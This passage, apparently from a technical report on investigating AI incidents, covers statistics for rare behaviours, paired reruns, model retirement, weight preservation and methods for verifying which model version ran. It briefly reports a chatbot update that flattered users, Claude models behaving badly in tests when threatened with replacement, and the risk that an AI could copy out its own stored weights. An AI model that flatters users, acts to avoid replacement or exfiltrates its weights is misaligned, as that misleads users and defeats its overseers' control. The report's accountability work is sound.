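| Runs without the behaviour | 95% Wilson upper bound | Rate that would have appeared at least once with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.35% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 157 | 2.39% | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1.27% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 0.30% |
| 29,956 | 0.013% | 0.010% |

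Rare behaviours matter because popular chatbots answer so many messages. If a million users send similar messages, a 1-in-10,000 behaviour will affect about 100 of them. An investigator who reran one of those messages 30 times would have a 99.7% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Such a result would not cast doubt on the user's transcript, which shows that the behaviour happened at least once.

Labelling mistakes become a serious problem when the behaviour is rare. Nobody can read 29,956 replies carefully, so the investigator will probably use another model to sort them. If that model wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will produce about 300 false alarms alongside the three real cases expected at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A person then has to check everything it flags. Missed cases are harder to catch, but the investigator can estimate how often they occur by having people read a random sample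 of the replies the model passed.

### Comparing the original prompt with the altered one

If an investigator runs the original prompt 200 times on Monday and the altered one 200 times on Tuesday, and the provider changes something overnight, the comparison can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the altered detail. It is safer to run the two prompts in pairs, one straight after the other in random order and with the same settings, so that any change on the provider's side affects both about equally.

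For results in pairs, Ku and Siddiqui recommend a McNemar-type analysis, which uses only the pairs whose members behaved differently. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the original prompt brought out the behaviour, and $c$ the number in which only the altered prompt did. With $n$ pairs, the estimated effect is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}.$$

Suppose that in a test of 100 pairs, $b$ is 15 and $c$ is 3. The estimated effect is 12 percentage points. If the detail made no difference, each of those 18 pairs would be equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen about 0.8% of the time.

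These calculations treat each run or pair as independent, which is often wrong on a hosted system. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider is likely to send successive requests to different GPUs, which may not behave identically. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, by contrast, follow-up messages in an affected conversation usually went to the same faulty server, so 20 of them would have given an investigator little more information than one.

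Statisticians correct for this by reducing the number of runs they count. If runs come in blocks of $m$ that share a server or an hour, and the correlation between outcomes within a block is $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 runs in blocks of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 69. If none of the 200 shows the behaviour, the upper bound on the rate is then about 5.3% instead of 1.9%. An investigator can estimate the correlation by spreading the runs over several days and accounts and recording which block each belongs to. Ku and Siddiqui ask for such records, along with the time of each run and any version information the provider returns.

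They also propose that a finding count only if the investigator kept the raw replies and fixed the alteration, the labelling rule and the analysis before looking at the results. The interval for the effect must exclude zero, and its lower end must exceed a threshold of practical importance set in advance. If the result falls short, they want the investigator to report it as inconclusive, not as evidence that the detail had no effect.

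### A worked example with two versions

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator runs an original prompt and an altered one 200 times each on the version live during an incident, then does the same on a later version that the provider has patched. The intervals are calculated using the statistician Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two rates, and the calculation assumes that all runs are independent.

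| Version | Original prompt | Altered prompt | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident version, $s_0$ | 24 of 200 (12%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 10 points | 5.1 to 15.4 points |
| Patched version, $s_1$ | 2 of 200 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 0 points | −2.7 to 2.7 points |

On the incident version, the detail clearly mattered. We can also infer something about the individual reply, because only 4 runs in 200 went wrong without the detail. If these counts reflect the true rates, at most 4 of the 24 bad runs would have gone wrong anyway, so removing the detail would have prevented at least 20 of them, or 83%.

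The result on the patched version is more precise, with an interval about half as wide, but it only measures how much the detail affects that version. With 20,000 runs of each prompt, the interval would shrink to about 0.2 points either side of zero, but the investigator would learn nothing more about the incident version.

The patched version also could not show the original effect, because its rate with the original prompt was only 1% and removing a detail could lower it by at most 1 point. An investigator who had only the second row of the table might wrongly report that the detail was irrelevant to the incident.

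### What a null result on a later version leaves open

If altering the prompt makes no difference on the patched version, several explanations remain possible:

- The detail triggered the behaviour on the incident version, and the patch fixed that.
- The detail never mattered. Something else caused the behaviour, and the patch removed it.
- The detail still matters, but the behaviour is now too rare to show it. If removing the detail still prevented five-sixths of cases, the rate would fall from 1% to 0.17%. It would take roughly 1,300 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting that.
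- The model would still write the harmful reply, but a new classifier blocks it.
- The developer used the published incident in training, so the new version handles that exact text well and might still fail on a paraphrase.
- A temporary fault on a server produced the original reply, and neither prompt would bring it out on a working one.
- The investigator's copy of the situation lacks something important, such as a stored memory. This would also spoil a rerun on the incident version.

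Investigators can test some of these explanations by paraphrasing the original message and by checking whether the API reports that it refused the request. Anthropic's API, for example, gives a category for each refusal by its recent Opus models. But investigators need the incident version to decide between the first two explanations, because both predict the same results on the patched version.

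The same request may also be handled differently on a later version. According to Anthropic's guide, a request with no thinking setting runs without a reasoning stage on Opus 4.8 and with one on Opus 5. Anthropic also recalibrated the effort levels between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "high" doesn't mean the same amount of work on both. If a customer has turned on automatic fallback, a request that Opus 5 refuses on cybersecurity grounds can go to Opus 4.8 instead. An investigator who copies a logged request and changes only the model name may therefore also change the reasoning settings or get a reply from a third version.

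A positive result on a later version is more useful. If the detail still raises the rate after the patch, a closely related system responds to it, which makes it a more plausible cause of the incident. This doesn't prove that the detail caused the incident, because something else in the conversation may have been a much stronger trigger for the incident version.

### Partial remedies when the incident version is gone

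An investigator who can no longer run the incident version may still be able to test the versions immediately before and after it. If removing the detail lowers the rate by about 10 points on both, it probably had a similar effect on the incident version. This reasoning fails if the update itself caused the behaviour, which is why the versions before and after Gemini 2.5 would have been misleading about its sycophancy. A rollback makes the problem worse. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it probably restored the earlier model, so agreement between the versions before and after the update would have counted as only one test.

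If the behaviour was common on the incident version but doesn't appear in reruns on the versions just before and after it, this suggests that something specific to the incident version was responsible. The reruns don't show which detail of the conversation triggered the behaviour. If the investigator has only one transcript, the behaviour may be rare on all three versions.

Another option is to run an open-weight model. If the incident involved one, the investigator can download the same weights but will still have to guess how the host served them. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which switching only the serving software changed benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

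If the incident involved a closed model, any open-weight substitute is a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical fraud case in which the regulator uses a substitute to show a pattern of harmful behaviour, but can't tell whether the original model or its input was the cause. They rate that conclusion as low-confidence and list measuring the uncertainty of such findings as an open research problem. Even a replacement recommended by the host reversed 38% of decisions in Ku and Siddiqui's data.

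A substitute is more useful for rehearsal. An investigator with only a few days of access to the original system could first use an open-weight model to test the labelling rule and find mistakes in the code.

If the provider has published the old system prompt, the investigator can also restore it on a newer model, but small omissions can matter. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran over two calendar days, the change of date alone made replies diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts. They measured differences in text, which needn't mean differences in behaviour, but an investigator should still set the date to that of the incident. The published prompt may also be incomplete, as xAI's was in July 2025.

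Restoring an old prompt on new weights tests a combination that may never have been deployed. If the behaviour returns, the prompt is a likely cause. If it doesn't, the prompt may still have caused the behaviour in combination with the old weights.

The investigator can also report bounds on the effect instead of a single estimate. Suppose earlier comparisons suggest that the two versions' rates on prompts like these differ by at most 15 points. In the worked example, both rates on the patched version were 1%, so each rate on the incident version would be between 0 and 16%. The effect of the detail would therefore be between −16 and +16 points, before allowing for sampling error. This range includes the true effect of 10 points but is too wide to show whether the detail made the behaviour more or less likely.

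Saved outputs can narrow the range. Suppose somebody had kept the 200 replies to the original prompt from the incident version, 24 of them bad, and could show that the two versions' rates of bad replies differed by at most 5 points on the altered prompt. The incident version's rate on the altered prompt would then lie between 0 and 6%, and the effect would be between 6 and 12 points, which is enough to implicate the detail. But the 5-point limit would be hard to defend, because the rate on the original prompt had fallen by 11 points between the same two versions.

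### Tendencies across versions and the cause of one incident

For some purposes, testing several versions gives better evidence than testing only the exact one that failed. A regulator may care more about how a company trains its models than about a single reply, and one snapshot can have a quirk that the next round of post-training removes. If five successive versions all flatter users who mention radio signals, the cause is probably something they share, such as the training data or the way the company rewards replies. The sixth version may well do the same.

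Ten thousand runs on one snapshot are still a sample of one version, so they can't replace evidence from more versions. Even if all five tested versions show the tendency, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of the developer's versions that have it extends down to 57%. The real uncertainty is larger because successive versions usually share data and methods, so they are not independent samples.

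To find the cause of a particular incident, however, the investigator needs the version that produced it. Suppose the five versions do respond to the mention of radio signals, but the account in the incident also had a stored memory asking the chatbot to be encouraging. That memory might have been enough to produce the praise, even without the line about radio signals. The investigator would then have found a real tendency but blamed the wrong detail for the incident. An investigator could also miss a real cause, because a routing fault can harm users for a month without leaving any sign of a tendency in the versions before and after.

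Evidence from other versions can help an investigator decide which details to test first and judge how plausible a proposed cause is, but it can't provide $p_{s_0}(x)$ or $p_{s_0}(x')$, the two rates that show whether the detail mattered in the system the user was talking to.

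## Model retirement and the keeping of old versions

Providers publish retirement dates for their named snapshots, so an investigator can usually look up how long the version involved in an incident will stay available. After that date, rerunning the incident depends on what the provider kept and who may use it.

### Notice, replacement and shutdown

A provider begins a retirement by notifying the customers who use the model, giving a date after which requests will fail and recommending a replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, such as its Codex coding models, but warns that it may retire previews with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for any publicly released model. Anthropic used to give much more notice. It gave 189 days for Claude Opus 3, but only 61 for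 Opus 4.1, with retirement in August 2026.

OpenAI gave six months' notice of GPT-5's retirement, but on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Neither appears to be a specialized variant, and OpenAI didn't explain the shorter period in its notice. The November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o is the closest outsiders can still get to the model that flattered users in April 2025, and it will leave the standard API on 14 January 2027.

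These minimums don't apply when safety or compliance concerns require OpenAI to move faster. This exception is sensible, but it means the versions investigators most want to rerun may disappear soonest, like the GPT-4o and o4-mini versions OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

The recommended replacement is a poor guide to how the old model behaved, as the approval decisions that reversed on Groq's suggested substitutes showed. The recommendation can also change later. Anthropic retired Claude 1.0 in November 2024, but its entry for that model now lists a Haiku model dated October 2025 as the recommended replacement. To find out which model a customer probably moved to at the time, an investigator would need an archived copy of the page.

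Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown. OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, which the company may provide in some cases. OpenAI doesn't mention investigators, but the offer suggests that it can still run at least some of the models it has shut down.

### How long models last

Ku and Siddiqui report a census, compiled by Siddiqui, of 22 model retirements at three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16.4 months and the mean was 18.7. Lifetimes ranged from 3.9 to 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. If an incident happens halfway through a model's 16-month life, the investigator has about eight months to rerun it.

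The census covers only a sample of retirements. Its release dates may not be when each service first offered the model, and some of its end dates were only plans. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, it uses 16 October 2026, which Google later moved to 20 October.

Its main weakness for incident work is that it counts only named models. With a minimum of 3.9 months, it can't include a version that a provider withdrew after a few days, and it doesn't count changes to prompts, filters or routing. In the 2025 and 2026 cases described earlier, the faulty state lasted between a few hours and about six weeks.

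### Different dates on different hosts

Anthropic's dates apply to the platforms it operates. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sets its own dates for the models on its Bedrock service, which sometimes vary by region. The table compares the developers' dates with the last date AWS planned to serve each model anywhere on Bedrock. The Claude dates come from Anthropic and from two editions of the AWS schedule, *Model lifecycle* and the later *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. The dates for Cohere's Command R come from Abraham and Bucknall.

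| Model | End on the developer's own API | Last planned date on Bedrock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 494 days later |
| Command R | 15 September 2025 | 19 August 2026 | 338 days later |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 April 2026 | 27 November 2026 | 221 days later |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 156 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 121 days later |
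| Claude Opus 4 | 15 June 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 15 days earlier |

Abraham and Bucknall calculate a gap of 143 days for Claude 3 Haiku using 10 September 2026, when AWS stopped serving the model in most regions. AWS scheduled the shutdown for 13 November in five other regions, including Seoul and São Paulo, and for 27 November in Canada. Google scheduled its own shutdown for 23 August, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. An investigator who read only Anthropic's page would have given up seven months before the last scheduled shutdown.

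The extra time mostly helps people who already have access. AWS bars new customers from models it has marked as legacy, and existing customers may lose access to one after 15 days without using it. Prices can also rise in the last months. Google Cloud likewise limited Claude 3 Haiku to existing customers. A bank that already ran its assistant on Bedrock could have repeated an incident there in the summer of 2026, but a regulator opening a new account would have needed an existing customer willing to run the prompts.

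Published schedules are not fully reliable either. AWS promises that a model will spend at least six months in the legacy state before it is retired, but in Canada it gave Claude 3 Haiku only 43 days. For models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, the notice period is whatever each model's documentation specifies.

A copy of the model on another host should have the same weights, but the filters, serving software and faults may differ. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, for instance, rarely affected requests sent through Amazon Bedrock. A successful rerun on Bedrock would be good evidence about the model but weak evidence about the rest of the original system.

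### Promises to keep the weights

A provider can end access to a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it deploys "for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs, but that much remained to be done to preserve some form of access to old models.

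Anthropic has since restated its promise to keep model weights, with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete them. It did so in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic also says there that it will try to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. That would matter to investigators, because incidents still need explaining after a company goes bankrupt, but Anthropic states only an intention and names no successor or custodian.

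The commitment clearly covers named public releases and, read literally, also covers one that Anthropic withdraws after three days. It is less clear whether the commitment covers a candidate version that only a small share of users receive in an A/B test, or an intermediate update that never gets its own name. Internal models are covered only if their use is significant, and Anthropic does not define "significant".

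Anthropic's commitment covers only model weights and does not mention system prompts, classifiers, routing rules or serving software. Of the twelve changes at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic described earlier, only the GPT-4o update and the withdrawn o4-mini snapshot involved a different model. In the other ten, a provider could have kept all the weights and still lost the part of the system that went wrong.

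This gap probably reflects the commitment's purpose. Anthropic lists four downsides of retiring models: some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when threatened with replacement, users become attached to particular models, researchers lose the chance to study them, and the models themselves might conceivably have interests at stake. Stored weights help with all four, but Anthropic does not list the difficulty of explaining past incidents.

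OpenAI's retirement policy includes no promise to keep weights. The company may keep them anyway, as the dedicated capacity suggests, but outsiders can't rely on that. Google publishes retirement dates and migration guidance for its models. Such dates aren't evidence that a provider has kept the weights, and Ku and Siddiqui caution that they aren't evidence that it has destroyed them either.

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its claude.ai app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant API requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of the model. The company does not commit to doing the same for every future model, but it hopes to make its past models publicly available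 again at some point.

Among hosts, Replicate comes closest to keeping old versions as a general practice. Abraham and Bucknall found that users can still call its old versions through the API, each by its own hash. This shows that a commercial service can keep old versions available.

### What each kind of retention permits

When a provider says it has "kept" a version, it may mean that the weights are in storage, that engineers can load them on a working server, or that they can restore the whole configuration. None of these means that outsiders are allowed to use the version.

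| What exists | Rerun it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | None until engineers get them running | Anthropic's general commitment |
| Weights on a working server | The original and altered messages on the old model, in a substitute configuration | Claude Opus 3 after retirement |
| The whole configuration | The full counterfactual rerun, by the provider | xAI's tests of Grok's instructions in July 2025 |
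| Access for an outsider | Any of the reruns above that the kept parts allow, without relying on the provider's word for the result | Old versions on Replicate |

To see what the second row leaves out, split the original system state $s_0$ into the weights $w_0$ and everything else, $c_0$. An investigator with only the old weights has to choose a substitute configuration $c$ and can measure

$$p_{w_0,c}(x) - p_{w_0,c}(x').$$

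The effect in the incident is the same expression with $c_0$ in place of $c$, and the two effects can differ a lot. If someone restored the flattering GPT-4o today with a system prompt it never had in April 2025, the line about radio signals might have a larger or smaller effect than it had then.

The investigator can reduce this uncertainty by trying several plausible configurations. If removing the radio line lowers the rate of praise by about the same amount under five different system prompts, the missing original prompt probably didn't matter much. If the effect appears under only two of the five, the investigator needs the original. This works for prompts, which anyone can write, but not for a secret classifier or a routing fault.

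The whole configuration can be restored only if someone saved all its pieces, which belong to different companies. A firm that builds a product on an API may even have left its own prompts with the provider. OpenAI's reusable prompt objects, for example, hold customers' prompts on its servers. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as their shutdown date and told customers to move the text into their own code. A firm that did not could lose the instructions its chatbot was using at the time of an incident, even if OpenAI kept the model. Fine-tuned models are at risk too, because OpenAI shuts them down on the same schedule as their base models.

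Outsiders can't always test a complete system as it was originally deployed. xAI had the complete Grok system for its reruns in July 2025, but outsiders had to take the results on trust. Outsiders can send messages to Opus 3 today and check each other's findings, but presumably with Anthropic's current app and filters around the model, so the system they test may differ from the one in use in 2024.

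Ku and Siddiqui want the record of an important AI decision to include the status of the model that made it. Their categories include restartable, held in escrow by an independent third party, reproducible from open weights, due for retirement, and unavailable. If the record describes a model as restartable or escrowed, they want it to identify the actual arrangement and its limits. This is useful because "retained" could otherwise mean anything from an archived file to a service that still responds to queries.

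### Storage, serving and old software

Keeping a model in service is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and it describes storing the weights as low-cost. It gives no dollar figure for serving models or storing weights.

A rough calculation with assumed prices shows the difference in scale. Take a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each, which fills one terabyte. Suppose that storage costs $25 per terabyte per month and that a server big enough to run the model costs $32 an hour. If $S$ is the yearly cost of storage, $G$ the hourly cost of the server and $h$ the number of hours it runs, the yearly cost of keeping one version is

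$$C = S + hG.$$

| Arrangement for one version | Hours of running | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage only | 0 | $300 |
| Storage and one week of reruns | 168 | $5,676 |
| One server running all year | 8,760 | $280,620 |

Storing twenty versions would cost $6,000 a year, while keeping all twenty running would cost about $5.6 million. The real gap could be wider, because a popular model needs many servers. Even if the assumed prices are wrong by a factor of five, the comparison supports storing many versions and starting one only when somebody needs it.

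The calculation leaves out the engineers' time. One commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* expected occasional restarts to cost nearly as much as running a model full-time. Another replied that most of the expense comes from answering millions of users, so a monthly restart would need very little computing, but conceded that the cost would rise if the software the model depends on was hard to install. The second commenter seems right about the computing, and the software could well become the larger cost after a few years.

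Saved weights need code that can run them, and providers keep rewriting that code. Providers also change their APIs. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects any temperature setting, for every model. An investigator who wants to rerun an incident on an older Claude model at the original temperature has to use an earlier version of the API, for as long as Anthropic supports one.

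A provider can save the serving software together with the weights so that engineers can restart the model later. Hardware is harder to save, since graphics processors wear out and companies replace them. Replies from newer processors may differ slightly, but this matters little as long as the incident occurs at the same rate. If the provider collects a few hundred replies to varied prompts just before it retires a model, engineers can compare them with replies from the restored copy. A trial restart once a year would reveal missing parts while the people who built the system are still around to find them.

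### Theft, harm and privacy

The strongest objection to keeping old models is that some may be too dangerous to keep. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom considers an AI that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as in biological weapons or cyberattack, and must be shut down quickly. Thieves might steal the stored weights, or the AI or a related system might copy them out. Haggstrom argues that if the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights may be unacceptably reckless and Anthropic should break its commitment to keep them.

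A thief with the weights can do more harm than a customer with API access, because the thief can train away the refusals and has no filter to get past. Providers already face this risk with the models they serve, whose weights sit on many connected machines. An encrypted copy kept offline, with the key divided among several people, would be a much harder target. Restarting the model from that copy would take longer, but an investigator can usually wait a few days.

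Sealed storage reduces the risk Haggstrom describes but doesn't remove it, so deletion might still be better for a sufficiently dangerous model. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases may allow this, although the company's only example is a legal duty. Before deleting such a model, the provider could run the incident and altered versions of the incident many times and save the replies for later investigators. Few model versions involved in incidents are dangerous in this way. The April 2025 GPT-4o mainly endangered the people talking to it, and that danger ended when OpenAI took it out of public use.

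If a provider keeps a harmful version in working order, somebody could put it back into service by mistake, much as old instructions got back into Grok's input in July 2025. To reduce this risk, providers can keep archived versions off public systems and run them only on isolated machines, with simulated tools in place of real browsers and payment services. An outside investigator could submit prompts under supervision and receive the replies without handling the weights.

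Escrow addresses the risk that the provider might delete an embarrassing version or go out of business. An independent body could hold a copy, though this would give thieves a second target. Alternatively, the provider could keep the encrypted weights while the independent body holds part of the key. Neither could then run the model alone, but the provider could still delete the file. With either method, the deposit has to include the serving software and configuration, or nobody will be able to run the weights as they ran before.

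Privacy is the hardest objection to answer when it comes to keeping complete configurations. A provider that archived every system state would also keep users' stored memories, which include intimate details about millions of people. Some users will have deleted a memory precisely because they didn't want the company to have it.

Providers can largely avoid this by treating the shared parts of the system differently from the personal ones. Weights, system prompts, classifiers and routing rules are the same for large groups of users, so a provider can keep every version of them without keeping anyone's conversations. It could save an account's memories only after the user, or someone acting for them, reports an incident and agrees to the memories being saved. But memories keep changing. If a user waits until May to report a bad reply from March, the account may no longer contain the memories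 the chatbot used, unless the product recorded the text it inserted into that conversation.

A provider could also keep the shared parts of each replaced configuration for a fixed period, and extend the period if someone reports an incident that occurred under that configuration. Ninety days would have been long enough for the failures of 2025 and early 2026 described earlier, which all came to light within about six weeks, but not for a harm that first emerges in a lawsuit a year later. The shared parts other than the weights are mostly text and code, so deleting them after 90 days would free little space.

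## Recording and proving which version was running

A provider could keep every old configuration and still be unable to help an investigator who doesn't know which one produced the harmful reply. Often the only clue is a model name, and the model behind a name can change many times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered `deepseek-chat` through its API since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. A customer can look up the release in DeepSeek's public notes, but only if they logged the date of the reply as well as the model name.

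A family name such as "GPT-5" is even vaguer, because it covers both a chat product and an API. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety tests, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't specify which dated snapshot, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the testers used. An investigator examining a harmful ChatGPT reply therefore can't be sure that the API snapshot is the same model, or that the published safety results apply to either.

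### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how common such gaps are. It has 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine developers that run their own APIs, and scored seven hosting services on a shorter list of questions. One person scored the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. They searched specifically for counterexamples when every provider scored zero on a question.

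| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in API model names | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A public map from each alias to its current snapshot | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the chat product | 0 of 7 |
| A way to tie an API answer to the version in the safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

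Anthropic is the only provider in the fifth row, and it qualifies only partly. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards.

The last row matters most for reruns. An API response usually includes a model name, but the provider fills in that field, and outsiders have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match those in the safety evaluation. The zeros cover only public evidence, so a provider with a low score may have excellent internal records. A regulator with the power to demand those records could learn much more than the scorecard shows.

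Six of the nine providers also have terms of service that may restrict outsiders from testing a model themselves. Cohere bans benchmarking outright, even though it earned the highest percentage score of the nine. The other five prohibit using the service to compete with them, which they could interpret to cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. An investigator who isn't building a rival model probably has little to fear from these clauses, but the provider can still close the account before any dispute is resolved.

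Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors, regulators and academics. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The timing of the notice matters because a provider that knows about a test in advance can prepare for it.

### From names to signed records

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want investigators to have "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. A provider's own labels are the weakest form of evidence for that link. Developers can easily log OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`, which labels the serving configuration, but it varies so much on a single pinned snapshot that a changed value is poor evidence of changed behaviour. OpenAI has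 deprecated both `system_fingerprint` and the `seed` parameter.

Replicate's hashes are better because the host computes each one from the contents of the deployed version, so it can't put a modified version under the old hash by accident. Abraham and Bucknall argue that someone who recorded the hash during an evaluation can later confirm that the served version is identical. This is true as long as Replicate runs the version it names, which customers can't check because they can't compute the hash of a file on somebody else's server. The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the deployed version, such as a live document store or an external tool.

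Hashing works less well for a secret system prompt. If a provider published a plain hash of one, anyone could guess at the wording and check each guess against the hash. A cryptographic commitment avoids this by mixing in a random number:

$$c = \text{Commit}(m; r).$$

Here $m$ is the secret content, $r$ is the random number and $c$ is the short code the provider publishes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the two properties a commitment needs: nobody can learn anything about $m$ from $c$, and the provider can't later produce a different $m$ that fits the same $c$.

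If OpenAI had published commitments to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, outsiders would have seen one code replace another late on 27 April, without being able to read either prompt. If OpenAI later gave an investigator the text and the random number, the investigator could check that the text matched that night's commitment. Publishing a commitment takes almost no effort, but the method still relies on the provider to be honest about which prompt it is using.

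A signature can tie a particular reply to a particular request. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposed extension to existing APIs, the provider hashes the user's request and the reply and signs the two hashes together. AEX also covers replies that arrive in pieces, as they do in most chat apps. The hash of each piece goes into the calculation for the next, so the signature no longer matches if someone deletes, reorders or edits part of the reply. A user with such a signature could prove that a chatbot wrote the words in a screenshot. Guan's prototype adds little computation compared with running the model.

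Guan says explicitly that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran or whether there was a hidden prompt. A provider could include the snapshot name and a commitment to the configuration in the signed record, but those would still be its own claims. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

This objection is decisive if the provider is lying. But in the incidents of 2025 and early 2026, the known problems were mostly mistakes and sparse records, and a signed statement made at the time would have settled many questions about versions. It would also stop a provider from revising its account later. A provider can still sign something false in good faith. In July 2025, xAI's upstream code accidentally added old instructions to Grok's input. An accurate record would have had to be computed from the text actually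 sent to the model rather than copied from the approved prompt.

The chaining that AEX uses for replies would also suit a log of configurations. If $e_i$ is the new entry, $H$ a hash function and $h_{i-1}$ the code for everything before it, the new code is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where the bars mean joining the two pieces of data. A provider that quietly removed an entry from April would change every later code. It would have to publish the latest code regularly, since otherwise it could rebuild the whole chain without anyone noticing.

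Trusted hardware can reduce the need to take the provider's word. Some chips have a sealed area that signs a report of the software loaded into it, using a key the provider doesn't control. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record that could cover the model, the system prompt, the inputs, the output and the result of a second model's check for leaks in the output. The same approach could cover a safety classifier. Song points out that customers then have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware instead, and that the method works only on certain GPUs and not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. It would have been difficult to apply to Anthropic's three faults of August 2025, since two of them affected TPU servers.

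### Checking the computation itself

Inference verification uses the model's own calculations as evidence of which version was running. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer after every 32 tokens and compresses them into a short proof. A checker with the same weights then feeds in the whole conversation, recomputes the values and compares them, allowing for rounding differences. This is faster than generating the reply because the checker can process the existing text in one pass.

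Ong and colleagues tested whether TOPLOC could detect a hidden system prompt, the layer that went wrong in all three Grok incidents. With one prompt, which told the model always to praise tacos, at least 67 of the 128 values failed to match in rough size, whereas honest runs on different GPUs and software never had more than 28 mismatches. TOPLOC also detected every substitution of one model for another in their tests. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and those are common kinds of silent update.

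A TOPLOC proof shows that the model would compute those values when given that text, but not that the model generated the text. *DiFR* explains that a provider could have a cheaper model write the reply and then run the advertised model over it to produce a valid proof.

*DiFR* proposes a check on the choice of words, called Token-DiFR. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise to each candidate's raw score and taking the highest total. If the checker knows the seed, it can recreate the noise and work out which token the model should have picked. The score for each token is

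$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c),$$

where $c$ is the token in the provider's reply, $v$ is the checker's choice, $\ell$ is a raw score, $g$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, "proud" has a raw score of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, while "worried" has a raw score of 1.0 and noise of 1.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so the reply should contain "worried". If it does, $\delta$ is zero. If it contains "proud", $\delta$ is 0.4, and many such gaps are a sign that something differs.

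In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Given 300 tokens, about the length of one chat reply, Token-DiFR could reliably detect a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens, so they would show up in a provider's overall traffic but not in a single transcript.

After an incident, a provider's engineers could use this method to check the harmful reply against each candidate snapshot and find the one that fits, if the provider had archived the snapshots and saved the seed and the full input. Providers could also use the method to catch their own faults. The researchers simulated a bug that incorrectly selected 1% of tokens, similar in effect to Anthropic's token selection fault, and detected it in a small Llama model. In a larger Qwen model, they had to combine the scores differently to detect the subtler version of the bug.

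Both methods require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to audit a model without revealing its weights. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and records the raw scores behind each token as it answers. An auditor later picks replies at random, and the provider has to prove mathematically that it computed them correctly.

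FlashProve-Next is the most ambitious of these schemes. Its published commitment covers the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rules, so a provider that changed its system prompt would have to publish a new one. After each reply, software chooses parts of the calculation at random and proves that they were correct. If a share $\sigma$ of the calculation was wrong, $k$ random checks would catch it with probability

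$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

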